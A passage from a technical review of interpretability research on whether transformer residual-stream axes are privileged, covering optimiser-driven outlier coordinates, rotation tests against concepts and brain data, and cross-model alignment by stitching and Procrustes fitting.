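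Rotating all the weights together slowed the training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by 16% and that of a small vision transformer by 96%, but hardly affected ResNet-50, a convolutional image network. In the transformers, rotating each layer separately slowed training less, and rotating each neuron's incoming weights separately caused no significant slowdown.

This pattern helps reconcile the slowdown with the result of Elhage and colleagues, whose rotated models trained as well as the baseline. Rotating the residual stream never mixes weights from different layers. In a matrix that reads from the stream, it mixes each neuron's input weights only with one another, which Maes and colleagues found harmless. In a matrix that writes to the stream, it mixes each neuron's output weights with one another, which they found somewhat more harmful.

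Maes and colleagues also trained GPT-2 using rotations chosen from the singular value decomposition of each layer's gradient and updated every 200 steps. GPT-2 trained faster than with no rotation, so the native axes are not the best ones for Adam. These experiments measure training speed, so they show that Adam's speed depends on the axes, but not that Adam creates outliers.

### Replacing Adam

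Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared optimisers directly in *From Attention to Activation*. They suspected that Adam makes networks favour some coordinate axes because it keeps its running averages along the same axes as the weights. To test this, they trained GPT-2 models of 130 million parameters with several optimisers and measured the kurtosis of the residual stream.

They also varied the normaliser and the softmax. An ordinary softmax forces the attention weights to sum to one, so a head must attend to something even when no token is relevant, and it usually attends to the first token. Their modified softmax adds 1 to the denominator, which lets the head attend to nothing. In the models with outliers, the largest weights were those acting on the outlier coordinates, so the optimiser must have given these weights larger updates than the others. They therefore designed OrthoAdam, which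 rotates the gradient of each weight matrix by a fixed random rotation, applies Adam, and rotates the step back. Maes and colleagues used the same method in principle, but OrthoAdam is intended to prevent outliers.

| Optimiser | Gain | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One per coordinate | Modified | 230.4 | 26.6 |
| Adam | Single | Modified | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | Single | Modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
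| Gradient descent with momentum | Single | Modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum | Single | Modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | Single | Modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | Single | Ordinary | 323.0 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | Modified | 380.9 | 26.7 |

All these models use RMSNorm. The gradient descent runs lasted eight times as long as the others, because gradient descent trains transformers slowly. On its own, the comparison between Adam and gradient descent could therefore reflect the length or course of training as much as the axes. The comparison between Adam and OrthoAdam removes most of this doubt, because the OrthoAdam model trained for the same number of steps as the Adam model and reached nearly the same perplexity, but its kurtosis was 3.0 instead of 140.0.

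The last two rows limit what we can conclude about Adam. Outliers returned when the model had an ordinary softmax or a separate gain for each coordinate, even though OrthoAdam computes its scaling along random axes. In longer runs, Kaul and colleagues measured the first token separately. GPT-2 with OrthoAdam and an ordinary softmax had a kurtosis of 446.4 at the first token and 20.2 at the others, compared with 141.5 at the others under Adam, so the softmax mostly affected the first token in this model. But in a Llama-2-style model of the same size with an ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam barely changed the kurtosis at the other tokens, which was 169.5 compared with 170.0 under Adam. That kurtosis fell to 6.9 only when they changed both the optimiser and the softmax.

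Kaul and colleagues call adaptive optimisers the primary cause of outliers. Their results support the weaker claim that Adam's axes matter greatly in some designs, while other designs produce outliers without them. They ran gradient descent only in combination with the single gain and the modified softmax, so these runs don't show whether changing the optimiser alone would have prevented outliers.

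### Training with Muon

Muon lets us test the same idea in larger models because it trains them nearly as fast as Adam. If we rotate the stream, the gradient of a writing matrix changes from G to QG and Muon's update changes from UVᵀ to QUVᵀ, so the update rotates with the stream. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-style models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They wanted to avoid outliers, which make a model harder to store with 4 bits per number.

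In most of their runs, Park and colleagues kept Adam for the embedding, because Muon takes a lot of compute for such a large matrix. The embedding stores each token's vector along the residual stream's axes, so Adam could still favour those axes from the first layer onwards. To prevent this, they placed a learned matrix between the embedding and the stream, and another before the unembedding. These matrices separate the embedding's axes from the stream's and can be merged into the neighbouring matrices after training.

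| Optimiser for the layers | Optimiser for the embedding | Gain | Added projections | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | One per coordinate | No | 1,818.56 |
| Muon | Adam | One per coordinate | No | 1,575.12 |
| Muon | Adam | One per coordinate | Yes | 703.23 |
| Muon | Muon | One per coordinate | No | 361.35 |
| Muon | Adam | Single | No | 66.69 |
| Muon | Adam | Single | Yes | 0.04 |

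Replacing Adam with Muon in the layers reduced the excess kurtosis by only 13%, and even with Muon everywhere it remained at 361.35, although Park and colleagues write that Muon eliminates the privileged basis created by Adam's scaling. The single gain had a larger effect, but the excess kurtosis came close to zero only when Muon, the single gain and the projections were combined. The experiment does not include Adam with a single gain and projections, so we can't tell how much of the final reduction depends on Muon.

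A model trained with the combined design remained free of outliers over a longer run of a trillion tokens. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model size and did not compare Muon with other matrix optimisers such as Shampoo.

Muon's effect is weaker in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares Muon with Adam in this setting. Muon gave lower activation kurtosis on four of eight benchmarks, slightly higher on two, and about the same on two. Changing the optimiser therefore doesn't reliably produce the large reductions found in pre-training experiments that also changed the architecture.

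### Large activations and aligned activations

An explanation of outlier coordinates has to account for both why some activations are very large and why they lie along the axes. A layer can write a very large vector to the residual stream in any direction, but a vector that is not near an axis would hardly raise the kurtosis.

Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, mostly explain the size of the large activations. They tracked activations throughout training in Qwen3, which uses softmax attention, and in a model with linear attention. They attribute the large values to three components. In softmax attention, a head can give irrelevant tokens almost no attention only if the scores differ widely, and the largest score in Qwen3 grew from 4 to 10 during training. In linear attention, the gates that control how much is remembered need extreme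 inputs to switch fully on or off. In a SwiGLU layer, a neuron's gate and up vectors become more parallel during training, so the neuron multiplies two similar numbers and its activation grows roughly with the square of its input.

Two of these components, the gates and the SwiGLU neurons, act along their own axes because they apply nonlinear functions to individual units. This can explain why particular units inside a layer become very large. It does not by itself explain why the residual stream would have outliers along its axes, because a writing matrix can send a unit's output in any direction.

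Between about steps 400 and 5,400 of training, Dong and colleagues observed spikes that moved from one coordinate to another. Later, the large values settled in a small, fixed set of coordinates. We would expect this if the architecture or optimiser favours coordinate axes in general and chance early in training determines which coordinates become outliers.

The role of the softmax is still disputed. Dong and colleagues follow earlier work that treats it as the root cause of outliers in softmax attention, and Kaul and colleagues found that restoring it brought outliers back. But Park and colleagues found that heads can attend heavily to the first token without outliers, at least in a model trained with Muon, a single gain and projections. In the model trained with Adam, these heads gave most other tokens strongly negative scores, while the outlier-free model produced the same effect with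 more balanced scores. Neither solution is mathematically necessary, because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

### Breaking the symmetry on purpose

The experiments described so far were meant to stop training from favouring axes. In *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) instead try to make training favour axes inside attention heads, where rotating queries and keys together normally leaves the scores unchanged. They add one unlearned bias vector to every query and another to every value. The model does not learn these biases because a learned bias could rotate along with the weights and preserve the symmetry.

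For each batch of training data, Silverstein and colleagues draw new biases from normal distributions. The query bias has a mean of 0.5 in every coordinate. A constant vector would still allow every rotation that leaves it unchanged, so they vary the biases to rule out those rotations. After training, the model uses only the mean biases.

Silverstein and colleagues mainly wanted to improve Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), an optimiser that treats training as frictionless motion. In physics, a rotational symmetry implies that angular momentum is conserved. Under ECD, this means that the weights' limited energy can go into circling among equivalent settings instead of moving towards a lower loss. They trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on 500 million tokens with four optimisers. The table gives the best validation loss from two seeds (lower is better).

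| Optimiser | Without the biases | With the biases | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECD | 3.93 | 3.35 | −0.58 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 3.84 | 3.67 | −0.17 |
| SOAP (a matrix optimiser) | 3.49 | 3.33 | −0.16 |
| AdamW (Adam with weight decay) | 3.38 | 3.53 | +0.15 |

The three optimisers that at least approximately respect rotations improved, and AdamW, which already depends on the axes, became worse. This fits the theory, but there were only two seeds, and the size of the effect depends on the activation function. These models used one with learned slopes. In ECD runs with the more common GELU, the biases improved the loss by only about 0.03, compared with 0.49 in a similar set of runs with learned slopes. The GELU models also had lower losses without the biases.

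The biases also give head space a direction that the model can use. Each key k receives an extra score proportional to k·b, where b is the mean query bias, so a head can raise or lower its attention to a token regardless of the query. In one first-layer head, the keys most aligned with b came from words that often begin sentences, such as "Considering" and "Given", while those most opposed to it came from word fragments. Silverstein and colleagues found that sentence starters were more common among the aligned tokens than the opposed ones in all 12 ECD models they examined. Average accuracy on logic puzzles rose by about 4.8 percentage points, but this was not statistically significant.

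Silverstein and colleagues measure alignment by the cosine between k and b, which is still not invariant in the finished model. If we stretch all keys in the directions perpendicular to b and shrink the queries by the same factor in those directions, b and every score stay the same. This changes the cosine but not k·b. The fixed bias therefore makes each key's dot product with b well defined, but not every angle in head space.

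### Causes without a known meaning

Together, the training runs suggest that more than one mechanism can produce outlier coordinates. Elhage and colleagues found outliers with Adam and a single gain, so separate gains are not necessary. Kaul and colleagues and Park and colleagues found them with separate gains and an optimiser that does not favour the stream's axes when it updates the weight matrices, so Adam's axis-favouring updates to those matrices are not necessary either. In both sets of experiments, the outliers almost disappeared only when the researchers changed both the optimiser and the architecture.

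We can fold gains into the weights after training, but they can still contribute to outliers because each gain is trained as a separate parameter tied to one coordinate. Training can therefore affect that coordinate differently from a direction between the axes.

We cannot tell from these causes what the outlier coordinates represent. Kaul and colleagues suspect that they are artefacts that represent no meaningful feature, because the same coordinates are large whatever the input. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model without outliers had a perplexity of 13.3, compared with 13.4 for the ordinary one, so a language model of this size does not need outliers to perform well. Dong and colleagues, however, cite researchers who consider outliers useful and often necessary for a model's abilities. The two views are partly compatible, since a model that has learned to use a large coordinate may depend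 on it even if another model performs equally well without one.

A high kurtosis is also weak evidence about the remaining coordinates. In the example with 1,280 coordinates, one extreme value raised the kurtosis from 3 to 74, although the other 1,279 were ordinary random numbers. Training can therefore favour a few axes strongly while leaving the stream's other coordinates as arbitrary as the architecture allows.

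## Tests of whether coordinate axes carry more meaning than random directions

Outlier coordinates show that training affects some axes differently from others, but not that axes carry meaning. In most tests of meaning, researchers rotate the activations, which preserves the information in them, and check whether single axes then match human concepts or the units of another system less well than before.

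### Rotating by degrees

Applying a random rotation Q to all the hidden vectors of a layer changes only the axes, so a linear readout can still recover any property as well as before. To rotate by a smaller amount, researchers use the fractional power Q^α, where α runs from 0 (the native axes) to 1 (the full rotation). Q turns several perpendicular planes, each by its own angle, and Q^α turns the same planes by α times those angles.

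For example, if one unit carries property a and another, uncorrelated unit of equal variance carries property b, the first unit has a correlation of 1 with a. After a 45-degree rotation, the units carry (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2, and each has a correlation of 0.71 with a. The correlation falls further in more dimensions. With 768 such units, a random rotation of the whole space leaves the best single axis with a correlation of only about 0.12. If the native axes had no special relation to the properties, rotation would make no difference on average.

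De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* that the same test can address two separate claims. One is that an axis recurs, meaning that separately trained networks have units with the same pattern of responses. The other is that an axis matches a concept people can name, such as grammatical number. Two networks could share a unit that nobody can interpret, and a concept could lie along an axis in one network and between axes in another.

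### Counting interpretable units in image networks

In early work on concepts, Szegedy and colleagues looked at the images that most activated single neurons and those that most activated random directions, and found both sets similarly coherent. Bau and colleagues replaced this visual judgement with a count of interpretable units. In their method, network dissection, a unit is interpretable if the image regions where it is active overlap enough with regions that people have labelled with a particular concept. In a late layer of the image classifier AlexNet, the count fell as they rotated the activations away from the native axes.

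Both findings can be right. A network tends to give similar images similar hidden vectors, so the images furthest along almost any direction may resemble one another. A random direction would then look coherent even if it didn't match a particular labelled concept.

Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation test to see whether activation functions explain the drop. If neurons are interpretable because the symmetries of ReLU single out the coordinate rays, rotation should not reduce interpretability in a layer without an activation function. They compared three networks trained on the ImageNet photographs: a standard ResNet-50, in which each block adds its result to the residual connection and applies ReLU to the sum; a version they trained without that final ReLU; and ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function at that point.

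Rotation lowered the number of interpretable units in the standard ResNet-50, as in AlexNet. The number stayed about the same in a modified version without the final ReLU, and it rose in ConvNeXt. It also rose for a convolutional layer inside a residual block of the modified ResNet-50.

However, the two networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units before rotation. Their counts could not fall by much, so they provide a weaker test than the standard network. The rise in ConvNeXt is also hard to interpret, because network dissection counts units, and a rotation can spread one strong signal over several axes that each pass the threshold. This would raise the count without adding a new concept. The experiment supports a link between ReLU and interpretable axes, but it does not show that axes are meaningless where there is no activation function.

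### Neurons that matter without recurring

Testing for recurrence requires comparing networks. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, combined such a comparison with a test of whether a network can work in rotated coordinates. Like Godfrey and colleagues, they rotated a layer of a small image classifier, froze it and retrained the later layers, but they then repeated this for each following layer in turn. Again, retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had kept random weights.

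Although the later layers depend on the axes of a trained ReLU layer, networks trained from different random starting weights did not arrive at the same axes. Brown and colleagues searched for the reordering of neurons that made two networks' activations correlate best. The correlation stayed far from perfect and hardly changed when they made the networks up to 32 times wider. For all but the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones.

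The success of weight averaging, a popular piece of evidence that wide networks learn the same neurons, overstates how similar those neurons are. If researchers reorder one network's neurons to match another's and then average the two sets of weights, the averaged network loses less accuracy the wider the networks are. Brown and colleagues found that averaging also improves with width without reordering, and even when one of the two networks is random. It improves in these cases because wide networks tolerate noise better.

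Brown and colleagues found that sharing early blocks led two networks to share axes. They copied the first few blocks of one network into a second, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from new random weights. Freezing two blocks was enough to raise the correlation substantially in both a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. Both designs have residual connections, which can carry the axes of the early blocks through to the later ones.

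### The axes of twelve language models

Language models are a harder case because no activation function acts on the residual stream. De Varda and colleagues tested 12 models with up to 3 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen3, Pythia and Mamba families, the last of which replaces attention with a recurrent mechanism. They averaged each model's residual stream over the tokens of a sentence, excluding the first token and any final punctuation or special token. In most models, the activations at these tokens were orders of magnitude larger than elsewhere, and including them inflated the results.

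The score, which Khosla and colleagues had earlier applied to networks for vision and hearing, works as follows.

1. For each unit of the target, such as another model, find the one axis of the model under test that correlates with it most strongly on a training set, whether positively or negatively.
2. Measure the correlation between the two on held-out sentences, reversing the sign if the training correlation was negative.
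3. Average these correlations over all the target's units.
4. Repeat the procedure with the model's activations rotated, and average over ten random rotations.

Reordering the units, flipping their signs or rescaling them does not change the score. These are the most common symmetries that remain in a layer with privileged axes.

To test whether axes recur across models, de Varda and colleagues compared Pythia-160M with 12 other models, including a copy trained from a different random seed, on 627 sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 on the native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The gap was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), and it was positive for all 12 pairs. The two Pythia copies had the highest correlation, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as for the other pairs, so the recurrence of axes doesn't depend on two models having the same design.

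De Varda and colleagues also compared the models with people, using brain activity that an earlier study had recorded in two experiments while participants read the same sentences. They matched model axes to voxels, which are small volumes of brain tissue, in the regions that process language. Random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in the first experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the second, and it did so in all 12 models. These correlations are low partly because the recordings are noisy. Even the most reliable voxels, which they selected for this test, had average correlations of only 0.089 and 0.131 between their responses to the same sentences in different sessions. The result in the second experiment became marginal when de Varda and colleagues matched only positive correlations. They attribute this to an unusual geometry in the late layers of the largest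 GPT-2.

The human-concept targets were five kinds of linguistic property. Three use pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, labelled by which input is acceptable, and two use ratings of 13,372 words. The table gives the average gap between native and random axes, and the score after optimising the rotation for each task.

| Property | Gap | Models with a positive gap | Score with optimised rotation |
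|---|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.678 |
| Grammatical sentences (12 subtasks) | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.778 |
| Correct category, as in "caterpillars, and other insects" | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.590 |
| Sensory ratings, such as how visible a thing is | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.598 |
| Emotional ratings, such as how pleasant a thing is | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.603 |

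The average gap was positive in all 12 grammatical subtasks but statistically significant in only eight. It tended to be larger for contrasts involving word forms, such as agreement, than for those involving sentence structure alone. The gaps also appeared at more than one layer. De Varda and colleagues checked all eight comparisons at four depths, and the average gap was positive in all 32 cases and significant in 28.

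### Distance from the best rotation

De Varda and colleagues found the optimised rotation by gradient descent, starting from the native axes, and scored it on held-out data. It scored higher than the native axes in every model and on every target. They therefore call the native axes "partially canonical", meaning better than random but well short of the best possible choice.

The size of this shortfall depends on what the rotation has to achieve. To match a single label, it only has to turn one axis towards the best linear readout of that label, so the comparison is essentially between one unit and a trained probe. We should expect the probe to score higher because it can combine hundreds of units. De Varda and colleagues also fitted one rotation to all 16 feature tasks together and got almost the same scores. This rules out the possibility that each task needs incompatible axes, but a space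 with hundreds of dimensions can contain many nearly perpendicular readouts.

The brain comparison has a less one-sided ceiling because one rotation must fit many voxels at once. Using all the voxels in the language regions, the first experiment gave scores of 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for native axes and 0.057 for the optimised rotation. The second gave 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067, respectively. In both experiments, the native axes scored about a third of the way from the random axes to the optimised rotation.

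De Varda and colleagues report that Khosla's group found native axes much closer to the optimum in vision networks and in the brain's sensory areas. They suggest that language may require the same units to serve more purposes, but leave the question open.

### When the preference appears

De Varda and colleagues tested whether the preference is present before training by comparing pairs of Pythia models with different seeds at 29 points in training, for five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At random initialisation, the average gap was 0.003, with a confidence interval from −0.001 to 0.007. This is close to what the rotation symmetry predicts, because initial weights usually come from a distribution that is the same in all directions. Apart from small effects of layer normalisation, nothing yet distinguishes an axis from a random direction.

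By the end of training, the gap had grown at every size and averaged 0.014 (interval 0.010 to 0.018), so most of the preference is learned. The largest increase came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 steps.

These runs also help explain why Brown and colleagues could find less agreement between trained networks than between random ones. In the four larger Pythia sizes, the raw correlation between the two models rose early in training, fell, and partly recovered, on both native and random axes, but the gap between native and random axes grew slowly throughout. A raw correlation depends on how similar two networks' representations are overall, so we can't use it to measure preference for axes without a rotated baseline, which Brown and colleagues did not have for their comparison between networks.

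### How much a small, consistent gap supports

Chance is unlikely to explain the agreement across models. All 12 models show a difference in the same direction, which gives a p-value of 0.0005, the smallest possible for 12 models in the statistical test that de Varda and colleagues used. But the models are not fully independent, since several are different sizes of one design, and every pair in the model-to-model comparison includes Pythia-160M. The confidence interval therefore describes how well Pythia-160M matches models like these, and a different reference model might give a somewhat different gap.

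The effect is small. Native axes had a correlation of 0.27 with their counterparts in another model, which corresponds to about 7% of the variance in a unit's responses. Random directions had a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to about 6%. In the idealised case of 768 units with one property each, rotation lowered the correlation much more, from 1 to 0.12.

The average also doesn't show how the effect is distributed across units. The average gap would be 0.02 if 4% of the units each gained 0.5 and the rest gained nothing, but also if every unit gained 0.02. In the first case, a researcher who found the right units could interpret them individually, while in the second, they would gain almost nothing from looking at any single unit. A consistent average across models is compatible with both cases, so it doesn't justify interpreting a coordinate chosen for other reasons.

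Outlier coordinates could produce part of such a gap even if no other axis is special. Suppose one of 768 coordinates varies a hundred times as much as the others. A random rotation spreads this coordinate across every axis, where its contribution typically varies more than three times as much as all the others combined. The rotated axes then all respond mainly to that one coordinate, so they match a varied set of targets poorly. Leaving out the tokens with extreme activations reduces this problem. De Varda and colleagues also standardised each coordinate, which removes the difference in scale if it happens before the rotation.

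De Varda and colleagues also fitted a linear readout from the activations for each linguistic property and measured the kurtosis of its weights, which is high when a few units carry most of the weight. In every model, kurtosis was higher on the native axes than after random rotation. They take this to mean that the model reads these properties from a small set of units, which might stop different computations from interfering. But because the researchers fitted the readouts themselves, the result shows that a sparse readout is available on the native axes, not that the model uses one. They also acknowledge that they did not test whether a sparse readout reduces interference.

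Most of these models would compute the same function with a rotated stream, so the gap is not a property of that function. The result supports a claim about what training tends to produce, since the evidence comes from many separate training runs. Yao and colleagues ask for such evidence before anyone attributes a geometric fact to language models in general.

### Why hard tasks might force neurons to match

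In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) give a mathematical account of recurrence whose conclusions differ for neurons and the residual stream. They start from the idea that a harder task has fewer solutions, so two networks that solve it should resemble each other more. They prove several theorems about when this resemblance extends to single units.

Suppose two ReLU networks represent the same information in a layer, so that an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns one network's pre-activations into the other's. In general, this map could mix the units. Now suppose that an invertible affine map also relates the pre-activations of the next layer. Each ReLU creates a bend in the next layer's values where its input crosses zero. An invertible affine map cannot add or remove bends, so they must occur for the same inputs in both networks. This rules out a first map that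 rotates the pre-activations by 45 degrees, for example, because one network would then bend along the axes and the other along the diagonals. The first map must therefore take each unit to a rescaled copy of itself if the unit's input crosses zero on the task's data and its output reaches the next layer.

The argument resembles the one that limits the symmetries of a single ReLU layer, but it applies to two networks that need not compute exactly the same function. It guarantees that at least a fraction m/d of the units match, where d is the width of the layer and m is the fewest units the architecture can use in that layer and still solve the task. If a task needs 100 units, at least half must match in a layer of 200, but the guaranteed fraction falls to about 3% in a layer of 3,200.

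This arithmetic shows why the theorem is compatible with the results of Brown and colleagues. Their widest networks had many more units than the task needed, so the theorem guarantees little about them. The theorem also assumes that affine maps relate the two networks exactly, but for real networks such maps are only approximate. Yamins and Nayebi prove a weaker version for approximate maps, in which the guaranteed fraction shrinks as the errors grow.

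Yamins and Nayebi also address why the networks should agree. They prove that in networks without redundant units, a match at the last layer spreads backwards through the earlier layers, one at a time, except for a vanishingly small set of weights. They leave to future work whether real networks are free enough of redundancy and whether training avoids the exceptional weights.

In transformers, they find that this mechanism applies to MLP neurons and attention heads but not to the axes of the residual stream. For attention, whole heads match in what they compute, but the coordinates of queries, keys and values inside a head are not fixed. Two models' residual streams can still agree up to an affine map, but the task doesn't select particular axes because the stream has no activation function to create bends.

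De Varda and colleagues found a preference for axes in the stream, where this theory does not predict one. The two results are compatible, because Yamins and Nayebi show only that the demands of the task do not force the stream's axes to match across models. Something else in training could still make them match a little. De Varda and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the MLPs play a role. If optimisation tends to make a stream coordinate take most of its input from a few MLP neurons, the coordinate could inherit their responses, and those neurons may recur across models for the reasons that the theorems give.

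### Directions defined by the output

Two other papers from 2026 measure the residual stream against the unembedding. The special directions they describe in the stream are not coordinate axes.

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, defines the prediction direction as the unembedding vector of the token a model currently predicts. This direction changes whenever the prediction changes, so it cannot be one of a fixed set of axes. In 18 models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, Guda removed the residual stream's component along this direction and split the rest by how much it varied between prompts. On prompts that call for a one-word answer, the prediction direction and the most variable directions together had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, however wide the model was.

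Guda then disturbed different parts of the stream while the models generated text. Disturbing the most variable directions changed the output immediately, and disturbing the next most variable group changed it several tokens later. The many remaining directions were also necessary for generation, although each had little effect on the next token.

These results are not evidence for or against the claim that coordinate axes are special. If we rotate the stream, the unembedding rotates with it, and the angle between a stream vector and the prediction direction stays the same once the final gain is folded in. Guda identifies a direction by its role in the computation, which is the same in any equivalent network. The direction would be just as easy to find after a random rotation like those de Varda and colleagues used.

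*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) also uses "axis" to mean the direction of the model's answer. In 12-layer models with 125 million parameters, Oskin converted what each layer adds to the residual stream into token scores and measured their angle to the final scores. The attention layers' scores stayed between 75 and 96 degrees from the final scores at every depth, while those of the last few MLPs moved closer, to about 55 degrees. The intermediate computation is "off-axis" in that it does little to promote the final answer directly.

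Oskin's explanation is that attention averages values from many tokens, which would blur the prediction if the values pointed towards it. In a test, turning the values 10 degrees towards the read-out increased the prediction error 64 times as much as a random turn of the same size. Without the averaging, the two kinds of turn increased the error by about the same amount.

Oskin aligned two models from different seeds by their read-outs and found that the coordinate frames in which they held their concepts were 89.7 degrees apart on average, about the same as for a random orientation. This comparison measures how concepts lie relative to the read-out. Because the alignment mixes each model's native axes, the comparison cannot show whether those axes matched beforehand, so it is not evidence against the recurrence of axes.

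Oskin describes the frame as a free choice that leaves the function unchanged. That freedom cannot come from the stream's rotation symmetry, because the symmetry rotates concepts and read-out together, and aligning the read-outs already accounts for it. The evidence for a free choice is that separately trained models performed about equally well with different frames, but models can perform equally well without computing the same function.

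Oskin also tried to choose the axes in advance, by drawing a random set of perpendicular axes for each training run and penalising correlations between the activations' coordinates along them. The models already had an inserted rotation and a penalty that controlled their angle to the read-out. Seven of eight runs produced a usable model, and in these the correlations were much weaker along the chosen axes than along other random ones. Perplexity rose slightly, from 19.1 to 19.5, and scores on two language tests stayed within the range of ordinary models. So training can organise a stream around axes unrelated to how the computer stores it, at least in a small model. But uncorrelated coordinates need not be interpretable, and Oskin did not test whether individual concepts lined up with individual chosen axes.

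## Comparing directions across independently trained networks

The axes of one network's residual stream match those of another only slightly better than random directions do. But the two streams could arrange the same information in the same way and differ only in orientation. If so, one network could be changed, without altering the function it computes, so that its activations equal the other's, and every direction found in one would have an exact counterpart in the other.

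A rotation can't exactly relate most pairs of independently trained networks, because networks that start from different random weights usually disagree on some inputs. We have to measure whether a rotation relates two networks approximately, for particular inputs and at a particular reading point, because we can't prove it from the architecture.

### Stitching two image networks

In stitching, researchers join the early layers of network A to the late layers of network B through a small connecting layer. They freeze both networks and train only the connecting layer to make the joined network accurate. The stitching penalty is the average accuracy of A and B minus the accuracy of the joined network.

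Godfrey and colleagues prove that if A and B differ only by elements of the intertwiner group, a connecting layer restricted to that group (for ReLU, reordering and positive rescaling) can reduce the penalty to zero. They tested this on 32 pairs of five-layer classifiers trained to about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Connecting layers restricted to reordering and rescaling lowered accuracy by less than about 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers tested, while an unrestricted affine map lowered it by almost nothing.

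The restricted layer did well for its number of parameters. Low-rank affine maps had much higher penalties, although even rank-one maps have more parameters than a set of scale factors. The networks' units therefore correspond to some extent.

The remaining gap suggests that many units in one network have no copy in the other. Suppose network A has one unit for French text and one for legal text, while network B has a unit for French text and a unit that adds the French and legal signals. A matrix can turn A's hidden vectors into B's, but reordering and rescaling A's units cannot. Some of the gap may also come from the search, since finding the best reordering is hard and Godfrey and colleagues had to use an approximate method.

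The affine connecting layer is trained on the task, so it can discard any information that B's late layers don't need. A penalty near zero shows that B can use the information in A's hidden vectors, but A's and B's vectors could still differ in many ways that don't affect the classification.

### Orthogonal Procrustes fitting

A more direct comparison, called orthogonal Procrustes fitting, finds the rotation that best maps one network's activations onto the other's, without using the task.

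1. Run both networks on the same inputs and put the hidden vectors into two matrices, X and Y, with one row per input.
2. Subtract the mean of each column.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ.
4. Take Q = UVᵀ. Of all rotations and reflections, this one makes the total squared difference between XQ and Y as small as possible.

If Y is a rotated copy of X, the fit recovers the rotation and leaves no error. The procedure returns an orthogonal matrix even for unrelated networks, so we can judge whether a rotation relates X and Y only by the size of the remaining error.

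Godfrey and colleagues compared this rotation fit with one that allows only reordering and rescaling, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In an early layer of their classifiers, the rotation scored 0.77 and the restricted fit 0.62. In a later layer, the scores were 0.51 and 0.44, so neither kind of map made the networks' activations equal in either layer.

### Rotations between copies of a language model

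*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that transformers with the same architecture compute the same function in residual streams that differ by a random rotation. The evidence comes from nine Pythia-70m language models trained from different seeds and from two-layer, 104,448-parameter transformers that check whether brackets match.

The main test uses sparse autoencoders, in which an encoder selects the active dictionary entries and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them. McCann trained an autoencoder on one copy of a network and applied it to another copy's activations, before and after a Procrustes rotation. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always guessing the mean, and negative for anything worse. The ranges below cover different reading points and, for the bracket networks, different pairs of copies.

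| Measure | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, bracket networks | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
| Explained variance, Pythia-70m | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of an entry's activity in the two copies, Pythia-70m | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Entries with a correlation above 0.5, Pythia-70m | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

A rotation helps, but the high explained variance is weaker evidence of shared features than it looks. In the bracket networks, McCann's autoencoders also explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, so an autoencoder can score well on data that contain no features. The correlations test features more directly, because they compare when the same dictionary entry is active in both copies. After rotation, about half or more of the entries in Pythia-70m still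 had a correlation below 0.5.

The same method shows that directions drift within a single training run. An autoencoder trained on one Pythia-70m copy at step 3,000 had an explained variance of −0.86 on the same copy at step 143,000, and a rotation raised this to 0.73.

McCann also argues that the rotations are uniformly random, meaning that every orientation is equally likely. In a stream with d coordinates, the squared distance between a rotation R and the identity, summed over all entries, is 2d minus twice the sum of R's diagonal entries. The diagonal sum is close to zero for a random rotation, so with 512 coordinates the distance should be about √1,024 = 32. The measured average was 31.99, and the eigenvalues of the rotations were also distributed like those of random ones.

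A matrix that only reorders the axes can produce both results, just as a random rotation can. For example, a matrix that moves every coordinate one place along, and the last coordinate to the front, has a distance of exactly 32 and evenly spread eigenvalues. McCann rules out this case separately by showing that the fitted rotations are no closer to a reordering than random matrices are. We would expect a nearly random orientation if neither the initial weights nor the optimiser strongly favoured any axes. The slight agreement between axes that de Varda and colleagues found in Pythia models is probably too small for these tests to detect.

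### The failure of raw cosine matching

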